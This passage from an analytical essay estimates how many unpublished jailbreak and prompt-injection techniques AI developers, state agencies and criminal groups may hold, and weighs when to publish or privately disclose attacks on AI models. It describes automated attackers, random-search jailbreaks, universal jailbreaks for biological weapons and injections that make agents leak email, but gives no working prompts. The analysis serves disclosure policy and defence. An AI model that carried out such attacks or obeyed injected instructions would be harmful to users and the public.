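The missing long leads and the missing zeros may not cancel out. The cryptographic record is consistent with a typical lead of one year or of more than ten, and 3.7 years is only a convenient middle value.

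### Reasons for a longer lead in AI

The clearest reason to expect private knowledge to run ahead is that a developer has inside access to its own model, which OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas relied on. OpenAI trained its most capable models to act as the attacker, so the attacker should also improve whenever the company builds a better model, perhaps before anyone outside can use that model. It could lead an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had produced simple failures, such as a single unintended action.

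Experiments with software flaws give some idea of how much a better model helps. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Mythos, the Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found three of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none. In this small test, people without access to Mythos who relied on just one of these models would have missed at least half of the flaws.

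AI companies also have commercial reasons to publish less than university cryptographers do. A technique may stay private just because nobody has written it up. Gidney says he moves between projects and can take months to describe a result, so part of Google's one-year lead on the quantum circuits was ordinary delay in writing up the work.

### Reasons for a shorter lead in AI

Most jailbreaks require no mathematical theory. An attacker can find them by trial and error, and the random search by Timm and colleagues broke two leading models this way for a few hundred dollars or less. Far more people can search this way than could have discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1974. Many of them share what they find on forums and chat servers, where others build on it.

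Developers also replace their models within months, but a new model doesn't necessarily stop an old technique. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that worked on Grok 4.3, and none worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A secret technique may therefore keep working after several of the prompts that use it have stopped working.

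AI may help outsiders catch up, as the duplicate reports to Linux suggest. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, none among the most advanced, on finding 95 publicly catalogued flaws that AI had originally discovered. Over forty runs, the models found 84 between them.

Using several models worked better than using one repeatedly. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 of the flaws for $66, while four runs of the best single model found 65 for $128. So if one public model can't find a secret, the holder still can't assume that the secret is safe from the others.

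This seems to conflict with the Mythos test, but that test used only six flaws and three models, and its flaws may have been harder. Neither test measured jailbreaks, and both used code that the researchers knew contained a flaw, which makes rediscovery look easier than it would be in a real search.

The few leads on AI attacks that outsiders can date are short. Amazon's technique for Fable 5 became public within about a week. UK AISI told two companies about its automated attack at least six weeks before publishing it in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). That is a minimum, since the institute must have spent time developing the attack first. The institute also kept a practical advantage after publication. It watched experienced engineers try to reproduce the attack from the paper and concluded that they would need substantial further research. Amazon and the institute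 both wanted the weaknesses fixed, so their leads are a poor guide to how long an intelligence agency could keep an attack secret.

### Whether secrecy slows the people who practise it

An agency's lead may not keep growing, even though it can read everything outsiders publish and give nothing back. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had chaired an industrial research laboratory, argued that secrecy slows research so much that openness is the better long-term strategy.

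Kantrowitz borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trying out ideas and eliminating errors, and argued that secrecy obstructs both. Someone with an unusual idea often has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen, which is hard when outsiders aren't allowed to know about the project. Errors survive because powerful people have staked their money or reputation on them. Critics can attack such errors in journals and at meetings when science is open, but in a secret project the argument tends to become a political fight, which the more powerful side wins whether or not it is right.

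He also thought the damage would grow, because people who see colleagues use secrecy to hide waste or win promotion will start to do the same. The habit takes time to spread, so a new organisation set up in an emergency can work very well in secret for a while, as the scientific organisations of the Second World War did.

Kantrowitz took an example from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected to open research because he feared that a few mathematicians would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed those countries' secret experts would miss what a few academics could find. If so, the NSA's experts might miss things too.

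*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, an online essay, finds the argument plausible but notes that Kantrowitz gave few examples. Private companies develop most of their products in secret, and they do not seem to fail in the way he predicted. One commenter accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but saw little sign that they worsen over time, since the NSA and the big defence contractors did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The commenter also cited differential cryptanalysis and the wartime atomic bomb project as successes of secrecy.

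The essayist replied that the bomb project was the kind of short emergency effort Kantrowitz had allowed for, and that a counterexample would have to come from an organisation that had long worked in secret. They agreed that the main uncertainty was whether the harm from secrecy stays fixed or keeps growing.

Differential cryptanalysis may not be such a counterexample. Coppersmith explains that IBM formed its team after a bank asked for a way to protect messages to cash machines, so the technique may have come from a new group in an ordinary company. GCHQ's work is a better counterexample. CESG, where Ellis worked, grew out of a secret body that Britain had set up after the problem with cipher machines in the 1950s, so it had worked in secret for more than a decade when Ellis had the idea of public-key encryption in about 1970. But GCHQ then made little use of the idea and missed digital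 signatures, which fits Kantrowitz's view that secret organisations suffer from a lack of outside ideas.

AI companies are young, and many of their researchers came from universities where they published freely. By Kantrowitz's reasoning, secrecy should not have slowed them much yet. It may have slowed an old intelligence agency more, so an estimate can use a lower rate of discovery for the agency.

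### Calculating the hidden stock

A hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for three days will have about 30 patients at any time. Private techniques accumulate in the same way:

hidden stock = new techniques per year × average years each stays private and working

By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, a holder who discovers ten techniques a year and keeps each private for an average of six months will have about five private techniques at any given time (10 × 0.5). This calculation applies when the holder has worked at a fairly steady pace for some time.

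A technique leaves the stock when someone publishes it or when it no longer works on any leading model. If each has a constant monthly risk, the two risks add up. For example, if each risk alone would remove the average technique after 12 months, the combined risk is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 a month, and the average technique stays in the stock for six months.

The estimates below use this method. Every input is an assumption, and some have more support than others.

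Suppose the developer discovers ten new techniques a year. Damianakis and Psounis list 34 techniques, including both jailbreaks and prompt injection, about three and a half years after safety-trained chatbots became public, so the entire open field has found roughly ten a year. Assuming that one company can match everyone who publishes is generous, but the company has an automated attacker and can see inside its own model. It also shares some findings with testers and other developers, so each technique stays private for only about six months.

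The state agency's estimated rate of discovery is based on UK AISI's finding that an expert needed more than seven hours to break a well-defended model. At seven hours each, one person working 1,750 hours a year could produce 250 jailbreaks. Most would be variations on known techniques. If one in 50 used a new technique, the agency would discover five a year. Several experts would find more, but not proportionally more, because they would often discover the same techniques.

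The agency tells nobody about its techniques and uses them sparingly. The estimate assumes that outsiders would take three years on average to publish a technique, a little less than the geometric mean for cryptography, and that changes to the models would also take three years on average to defeat it. The average technique therefore lasts 18 months before one or the other happens.

The criminal group discovers one new technique a year and uses it constantly to make money. Developers notice and block it after an average of three months, while outsiders would take a year to publish it. The combined risk of blocking or publication is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 a month, so the technique lasts 2.4 months on average.

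| Holder | New techniques a year | Average time until someone publishes | Average time until it stops working | Average time in stock | Estimated stock | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5 | 0.7–35 |
| State agency | 5 | 36 months | 36 months | 18 months | 7.5 | 1–53 |
| Criminal group | 1 | 12 months | 3 months | 2.4 months | 0.2 | 0.03–1.4 |

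A stock of 0.2 means that the group usually has no secret technique. If its discoveries come at random, it has at least one about 18% of the time.

The agency's figure of 7.5 techniques assumes that its stock has had time to reach its full size. Chatbots of this kind are only about four years old, so an agency that started when they first appeared would now have about seven techniques, and the difference is small enough to ignore. It would matter for longer leads. If each technique lasted four years on average, the stock would so far have reached only 63% of its eventual size.

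These numbers also give a hidden share. If all 34 techniques on the public list still worked, the developer's five would make up 13% of the 39 techniques known to it or to the public. The agency's 7.5 would make up 18% of the 41.5 known to it or to the public. Adding the stocks of different holders together would overstate the total if any of them had discovered the same technique.

### Which assumption matters most

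The ranges in the table allow each discovery rate to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and each average time by a factor of three. Treating both as independent 90% ranges and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of about seven, so the plausible range for the true stock runs from a seventh of the estimate to seven times it. The factor would be 15 if both guesses were wrong by the full amount in the same direction, but that is unlikely because they are independent.

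About two-thirds of this uncertainty comes from the discovery rate. The state agency's estimate depends heavily on the guess that one jailbreak in 50 uses a new technique. If it were one in ten, the agency would find 25 new techniques a year and have a stock of 37.5. If it were one in 250, the stock would be 1.5. Increasing the average time in stock from six months to four and a half years has a smaller effect, raising the stock from 2.5 to 22.5.

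The estimate can therefore depend more on how finely someone sorts jailbreaks into techniques than on the history of cryptography. Two people could agree on every fact about an agency and still give very different estimates because one counts two kinds of role-play as separate techniques and the other counts them as one. Kantrowitz's argument affects the estimate much less. If secrecy prevented a quarter of the agency's discoveries, its stock would fall from 7.5 to 5.6.

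### A check from the statistics of unseen species

Biologists have a similar problem when estimating how many species they have not yet seen. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces the problem from surveys of Alpine plants and butterflies to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. They realized that the number of species seen only once indicates how much is still missing. If many have been seen only once, the next observation may well be of a new species.

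Darroch and Ratcliff turned this into an estimate of the total:

estimated number of kinds = kinds seen ÷ (1 − kinds seen once ÷ total observations)

For example, a developer may have records of 200 successful jailbreaks that use 34 different techniques, 12 of which appear only once. The next success has about a 12 in 200, or 6%, chance of using a technique the developer has not seen. The estimated total is 34 ÷ 0.94, or about 36 techniques, so about two are missing from the records.

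That is fewer than the estimates for the developer and the agency. The calculation works only if the records are a fair sample, and an agency's best techniques won't appear in them if it never uses those techniques. In the prompt injection competition, if each of the 27 strategies appeared at least twice among the 8,648 successful attacks, the formula would put the number of missing strategies at zero. The formula estimates what people who take part openly have yet to find, so its result is best treated as a minimum.

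### Updating the estimate on signals

An outsider can then adjust the estimate with likelihood ratios. Before looking at any signals, the outsider might give the state agency a 25% chance of having one secret technique, a 50% chance of having seven or eight, and a 25% chance of having 50. Suppose each technique has a 1% chance per year of turning up in a public report of an attack:

1. With one technique, the chance of a year without any report is 99%. With 7.5 it is about 93%, and with 50 it is about 61%.
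2. Multiplying these by the starting chances gives 0.248, 0.464 and 0.151, which add up to 0.862.
3. Dividing each by the total gives the new chances. After a quiet year, the chance of the large stock has fallen from 25% to about 18%.

If a report appears and investigators can attribute the attack to this agency, the same method raises the chance of the large stock from 25% to 72%. One such report would therefore change the estimate much more than a year without one. If nobody knows who made the attack, the outsider has to divide the effect among all the possible holders, so the estimate for each changes less.

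No such capture is on record, so a reasonable estimate is that a leading developer has between one and a few dozen unpublished jailbreak techniques, a capable state agency could have about as many and keep them secret longer, and most criminal groups have none. If the assumptions are roughly right, secrets in this field usually last for months or a year or two, and much less often for decades.

### Common errors

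Several mistakes can distort the result far more than a slightly wrong lead time:

- Counting instances as techniques. An agency that makes 250 jailbreaks a year and keeps each for 18 months would seem to have 375 secret attacks, when it has seven or eight new techniques and a great many variations.
- Treating withheld details as the property of one holder. FAR.AI, for example, removed some information from its published report but offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers who ask for it.
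- Mixing easy and hard targets. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so a discovery rate measured on them would greatly exaggerate what the same people could do against the best-defended models.
- Counting a technique after it has stopped working. It may still be unpublished, but it no longer gives its holder a way in.

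## Whether to publish an attack, given the likely lead

Publishing a new attack on an AI model warns developers and users, but it also gives the method to attackers who lacked it. If the attackers who matter already have the method, publishing helps them little and the warning is more useful. An estimate of how much private attack knowledge exists can therefore change the decision whether to publish.

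### A rule for publishing

Let p be the chance that capable attackers have the attack already or will have it before defences are ready. B is the harm that publication prevents if they do, and C is the harm it causes if they do not. On average, publishing does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 2 and C is 3, in whatever units of harm the researcher prefers, the threshold is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

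This reasoning predates chatbots. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a study by Shapiro and Siegel on when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. Shapiro and Siegel concluded that the effect on security depends on how likely the attackers are to have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses. The first is close to p, and the second largely determines B.

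The estimated stock of secret techniques can suggest a starting value for p. Suppose there are 37 or 38 working jailbreak techniques that no public source describes. If all were equally easy to find, a state agency with 7.5 of them would have about a 20% chance of holding any particular one. Nobody knows the real total, so 0.2 is only a rough estimate.

The researcher must then allow for what attackers might discover while the developer prepares a defence. Suppose this takes six months:

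1. If attackers have an even chance of finding the attack every two months, the chance that they miss it for six months is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.
2. The chance that they lack the attack now and still lack it after six months is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1. So p is 0.9, and the researcher should publish.
3. If attackers find only 5.7% of such attacks a year, the rate from RAND's study of software exploits, the chance that they miss this one for six months is about 97.1%. The chance that they still lack it is 0.8 × 0.971 = 0.78, so p is only 0.22 and the researcher should hold the attack back.

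With these values of B and C, the decision changes when the half-life is exactly six months. Two intermediate assumptions from earlier calculations both fall on the side of holding back:

| Assumed speed of rediscovery | Chance of rediscovery in six months | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of two months | 87.5% | 0.90 | Publish |
| Average of 12 months, as assumed for a developer's jailbreak technique | 39% | 0.51 | Hold |
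| 21% in the first year, as for new exploits in the RAND data | 11% | 0.29 | Hold |
| 5.7% a year, as for RAND's whole stockpile | 2.9% | 0.22 | Hold |

The RAND data end in 2016, so the rates may now be too low. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. The result for a 12-month average is also close enough to the threshold that a small change would reverse it. If the developer needed nine months instead of six, p would rise to 0.62.

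### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares publishing with doing nothing, but a researcher can also tell the developer privately. Suppose a private report would let the developer prevent three-quarters of the harm that publication would prevent, without informing any attackers. If p is 0.22, the private report prevents an average of 0.33 units of harm, while publishing causes a net 1.9 units. If p is 0.9, publishing is still slightly better, preventing a net 1.5 units compared with 1.35 for the private report. The private option raises the threshold for publishing from 0.6 to about 0.86.

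A private report is useful only if the developer can and does act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google disagrees and says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 partly support both views, because OpenAI worked on fixes for the specific jailbreaks but the institute expected to find similar ones.

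When no fix is coming, the rule can wrongly favour publishing, because attackers will probably find the attack eventually and p approaches 1. A warning prevents harm only if somebody can use it, so B may be much lower in this case. If B is 0.2 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.94, and if B is zero, publishing is never justified on security grounds.

This problem is likely to be common in AI. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems. It describes most of them as fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws, often because they arise from how a model learns or from its training data. A developer may therefore have no faulty line of code to correct.

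People can sometimes protect themselves from a flaw that nobody can remove. A company that learns of a new prompt injection can stop its AI agent from sending email without approval. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is different, because the weapon's possible victims can do little to protect themselves even if they know about it.

Matt Blaze, who wrote about the NSA's lead, faced a similar decision over mechanical locks in 2003. He published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the quarrel partly to a difference between professions, because Blaze came from computer security, where researchers expect to publish.

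A researcher can also publish only part of an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper's general idea, its detailed results, its code and any ready-made tools help different people. Publication most helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Skilled attackers can rebuild the code from a detailed paper, so withholding the code mainly stops less skilled ones.

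Partial publication may delay others only briefly. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its text generator, GPT-2, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. Google described its quantum circuits with a zero-knowledge proof instead of publishing them, but they stayed secret for only 63 more days. But experienced engineers could not easily reproduce UK AISI's automated jailbreak from the published paper, so leaving out practical details can still protect against some attackers.

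### Why publication may help attackers more in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after AI researchers had begun to borrow arguments about publication from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing a flaw often helps defenders in computer security. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers may well have found the flaw anyway, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

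Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which are much harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, and it would sometimes mistake real voices for artificial ones.

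Attackers can also use a detector to find the fakes it misses. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that others could study and learn to detect such articles. When they used Grover's detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector had first trained on many of them.

Publication may tell defenders little. A company as large as Facebook employs many AI researchers, who could probably discover an attack method themselves, while many attackers could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that people could misuse would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

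They also warned against considering only the most capable attacker. Suppose p is 0.9 for a state agency and 0.1 for ordinary criminals, and that B is 2 and C is 3 for each. Publishing prevents a net 1.5 units of harm by the agency but adds a net 2.5 units by criminals, so the researcher should hold the attack back even though the agency very likely has it already.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could use it. Their approach works only if others also hold back, and Schrottenloher, for example, did not follow Google in doing so.

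Their argument applies only partly to attacks on AI models, because they were writing mainly about people who use AI to harm others. A jailbreak of a closed model resembles a flaw in a website, because the developer controls every copy and can change its filters for all users at once. This strengthens the case for telling the developer. An open-weight model is more like Blaze's locks, since nobody can fix every copy.

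### Openness, delay and lasting secrecy

Supporters of open publication argue that attackers will find a method anyway and that defenders can't prepare for something they have never seen. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds a reason specific to machine learning. Organisations often adapt these systems to their own needs, so an organisation may have to try an attack to find out whether it works on its version. CSET therefore recommends that researchers inform users as well as developers, and make more effort to include working exploits. This argument is stronger for systems that each user has modified than for a chatbot that everyone uses through the same company.

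Publishing also gives everyone the same evidence about a threat. In March 2026, on the day Google announced its secret circuits, the quantum computing company Oratomic published complete estimates for a different machine that could break encryption. According to PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Oratomic argued that withholding the results would slow the whole field, and that credible figures would give governments and industry a shared reference point instead of speculation.

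Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer to delay publication, up to a fixed limit. They oppose posting a powerful jailbreak immediately, because attackers could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it. They also oppose permanent confidentiality, because it hides from the public how serious the risks are and how quickly companies respond. They propose that researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed deadline, but keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee also want to adapt the software industry's disclosure practice to AI, where they say reporting has mostly been improvised.

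A deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, and it suits the rule because p rises while a flaw stays unfixed. But the developer may still have no defence when the deadline arrives. Publishing details then would help attackers and few defenders, so a fixed deadline works best for flaws that someone can fix or users can avoid.

The case for lasting secrecy is strongest when no defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of uranium enrichment research, which could have helped both India and Pakistan build nuclear weapons if someone had published it in the 1960s. It would not have helped either country defend itself against those weapons. The same reasoning might apply to a jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a biological weapon and that no developer could block.

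Marin Ivezic, who runs PostQuantum, expects governments and company lawyers to move towards complete silence. The rediscovery of Google's circuits persuaded Gidney that Google should have published them, but Ivezic thinks officials will conclude that partial disclosure fails and that announcing nothing is safer. He also expects them to worry that each published advance helps other countries plan their own programmes.

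Ivezic thinks the case for openness is stronger, because defenders use the same papers to decide how quickly to replace their encryption. Secrecy also makes fraud easier, because once people expect the best results to be secret, anyone can claim a breakthrough and say that national security prevents them from proving it. He suggests asking for a public demonstration that doesn't reveal the method, such as factoring a large number that nobody has factored before. A person who claims to have a secret jailbreak could similarly demonstrate it on harmless test requests that someone else chose.

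### The dispute between the NSA and academic cryptographers

American cryptographers tried voluntary restraint in the 1980s, after a public dispute with the NSA. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University, and warned that publishing papers on encryption might violate arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed.

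Martin Hellman planned to present work at the conference with two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak because the university might find it harder to pay their legal costs. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

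*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that in 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret. He faced two years in prison if he described it to anyone except federal agents. The office withdrew the order that June, after protests. In May, lawyers at the Justice Department had advised that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas was unconstitutional. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) notes that this opinion was not binding.

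Inman first sought a law to restrict research on cryptography, but found no political support for one. At his request, the American Council on Education then set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and others, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary system:

- Researchers would send papers on cryptography to the NSA at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
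- The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

Davida was the only member to vote against it. He objected that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

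The scheme restrained very little. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and thought that two of them affected national security. Everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Forty-six papers is a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, though some may have come from MIT, which already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA. Pierce, who wanted Congress to pass a law, wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme, but he took that phrase from a book published in 1982, when the scheme was new.

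The NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would get past the reviewers. It had reason to doubt it could recognise such work early. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency had approved the government grant that Ron Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal was too general for its reviewers to see the threat. An American scheme also had little control over foreign researchers such as Biham and Shamir, who helped make differential cryptanalysis public.

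The review continued for about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography. The NSA had meanwhile turned to research funding and national standards, which it could influence more easily.

The damage was smaller than Inman had feared. Other countries adopted the new methods slowly, and he said that the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had predicted. He also came to agree with Hellman in part. By 2014 he was worried about thefts from private companies, including the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, and said he would now ask how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect those companies.

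Despite the outcome, Hellman regretted listening to his ego during the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides. Researchers who gain recognition by publishing have a reason to set p and B too high, while an agency that benefits from silence has a reason to set them too low.

The history is only a partial guide to publishing attacks on AI. Most of the disputed work showed people how to build better encryption, so it helped defenders directly. The scheme also covered a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, whereas anyone with a chatbot account can look for a jailbreak.

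### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US agency finds a software flaw, officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) whether to disclose it. As Clary explains, they are supposed to disclose it when the interest in fixing it outweighs the government's interest in exploiting it. The government first acknowledged the process in 2014, after allegations that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw and kept it secret. The government denied those allegations.

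Unlike a researcher, a state can gain intelligence by keeping a flaw secret. If it tells the software maker privately, C is close to zero, and it should disclose when p × B is greater than the value of the intelligence it would lose. With B at 2 and p at 0.22, disclosure prevents an average of about 0.45 units of harm, so an agency would keep a flaw secret if its intelligence value were higher than that. With p at 0.9, the threshold rises to 1.8.

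Low rates of rediscovery therefore favour secrecy. Clary argued that if the NSA's flaws last as long as those in the RAND study, officials acting in good faith might rarely vote to disclose one. But rediscovery rates leave out theft. If there is a 10% chance that someone steals the agency's files within six months, p in the slow case rises from 0.22 to 0.30. A theft can also expose a whole stockpile at once, as the Shadow Brokers leak did, so officials who consider flaws one at a time may underestimate the total risk.

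Outsiders can't easily check how officials strike this balance. The researcher Jason Healey estimated that the NSA held only dozens of exploitable flaws (Fortune, 2016). He had expected hundreds, and had "moderate confidence" in the lower figure, which he based on interviews, budgets and public documents. A small stockpile could mean that the agency disclosed most of what it found, or that it found little.

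Healey has since argued that the process needs to change. He and Michael Daniel write in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI is about to uncover a large number of new flaws. If many people can find the same flaw with similar tools, p will be higher than it was in 2017, and secrecy will be harder to justify.

The White House's November 2017 charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process does not mention attacks on AI models, so it is unclear whether the process covers them. The charter applies to weaknesses in information systems that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it excludes the misuse of a product's existing features. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's email seems to qualify. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon fits less well, because it doesn't expose or damage anyone's information, and officials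 could call it misuse of an ordinary feature.

The process also relies on software makers being able to fix the flaws they learn about, but a weakness in a model may not be fixable. Ivezic wants a similar process for quantum attacks on encryption, with published criteria and a preference for telling defenders what they need to know. A version for AI would also need a rule for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

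## Channels and rules for disclosing attacks on AI models

Where a researcher can report a serious attack depends on who made the model and what harm the attack allows. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks but usually require secrecy in return. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

### What each developer accepts

| Channel | Attacks it accepts | Reward | May the finder publish? | May the finder warn other companies? |
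|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological risks | $50,000 | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
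| Anthropic's security bounty | Software flaws, but not jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes |
| Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Software flaws, but not jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks | No agreed rule for jailbreaks | No agreed rule for jailbreaks |

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward. Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, and all communication with OpenAI.

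Anthropic's weapons bounty has similar rules. In an earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, researchers attacked filters that the company had not yet released. A developer that finds a weakness this way can remove it before an outside attacker has a chance to use it.

Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme after the suspension of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement through HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive security reports. Anthropic also promised to set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

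Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this programme is more open because of government pressure, not because cyberattacks are less dangerous than weapons. But there is also a security reason to treat the two differently, because defenders can repair the software flaws that a cyber jailbreak helps people find, while the possible victims of a weapon have no such remedy.

Anthropic accepts reports of other jailbreaks of its models by email. Its security bounty policy, as of May 2026, gives one address, and its page on voluntary commitments gives another. The bounty does cover some attacks on AI agents, such as getting the programming agent Claude Code to run commands without the user's permission. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against people who follow the bounty policy in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not clearly protect people who test for jailbreaks,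 because jailbreaks are often outside a programme's scope and trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules.

Google prefers people to report bad answers from within its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked. Google did not acknowledge reports made with the button and said it might not act on those made with the form. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to the email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

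### How confidentiality creates private knowledge

Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have blocked it. Paying finders for secrecy may also keep some attacks away from criminals. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

These reasons explain delayed disclosure and rewards better than they explain permanent silence. In its announcement, OpenAI does not give a reason for the confidentiality agreement. One plausible reason is that a jailbreak may still work on another company's model after it has been fixed, or help someone find a similar jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary but think the current agreements mainly protect the companies' reputations, since developers like to advertise that their models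 have withstood outside testing.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that companies may ignore reports for legal reasons. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that if a company documents the risks of its models, people who later sue it could use the record to show negligence. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that SpaceXAI or any other company has ignored a report for this reason.

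A permanent confidentiality agreement can greatly increase the number of attacks that stay private. Suppose researchers submit ten new jailbreak techniques a year, and other people would take an average of 12 months to discover and publish each one:

1. If the finders may publish after three months, no technique stays private for longer than that. Other people will publish some of them sooner, so the average is 12 × (1 − e^(−3/12)), or about 2.7 months. At any time, about two of the techniques are unpublished.
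2. If the finders may never publish, each technique stays private until someone else publishes it, which takes 12 months on average. About ten are then unpublished at any time.

The developer may have blocked all ten attacks on its own models. In that case, they count as privately known working attacks only if they still work on other companies' models, which is likely when the finder cannot warn those companies.

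Confidentiality also hides how long the developer's lead lasted. In a report on how well its safeguards work, Anthropic says that its bounty and other testing revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it has effective remedies. An outsider can't tell from this how many there were, when people found them, or whether two people found the same one.

Some researchers may keep an attack to themselves because they do not want to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). On the forum Hacker News, one person wrote that OpenAI's biology bounty matched their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the report on Fable 5 for Anthropic and earlier built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has also asked why anyone would sign one to tell a company about its faults. If a researcher refuses and stays silent, the attack remains private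 and the developer cannot fix it.

### Why the software routine fits models poorly

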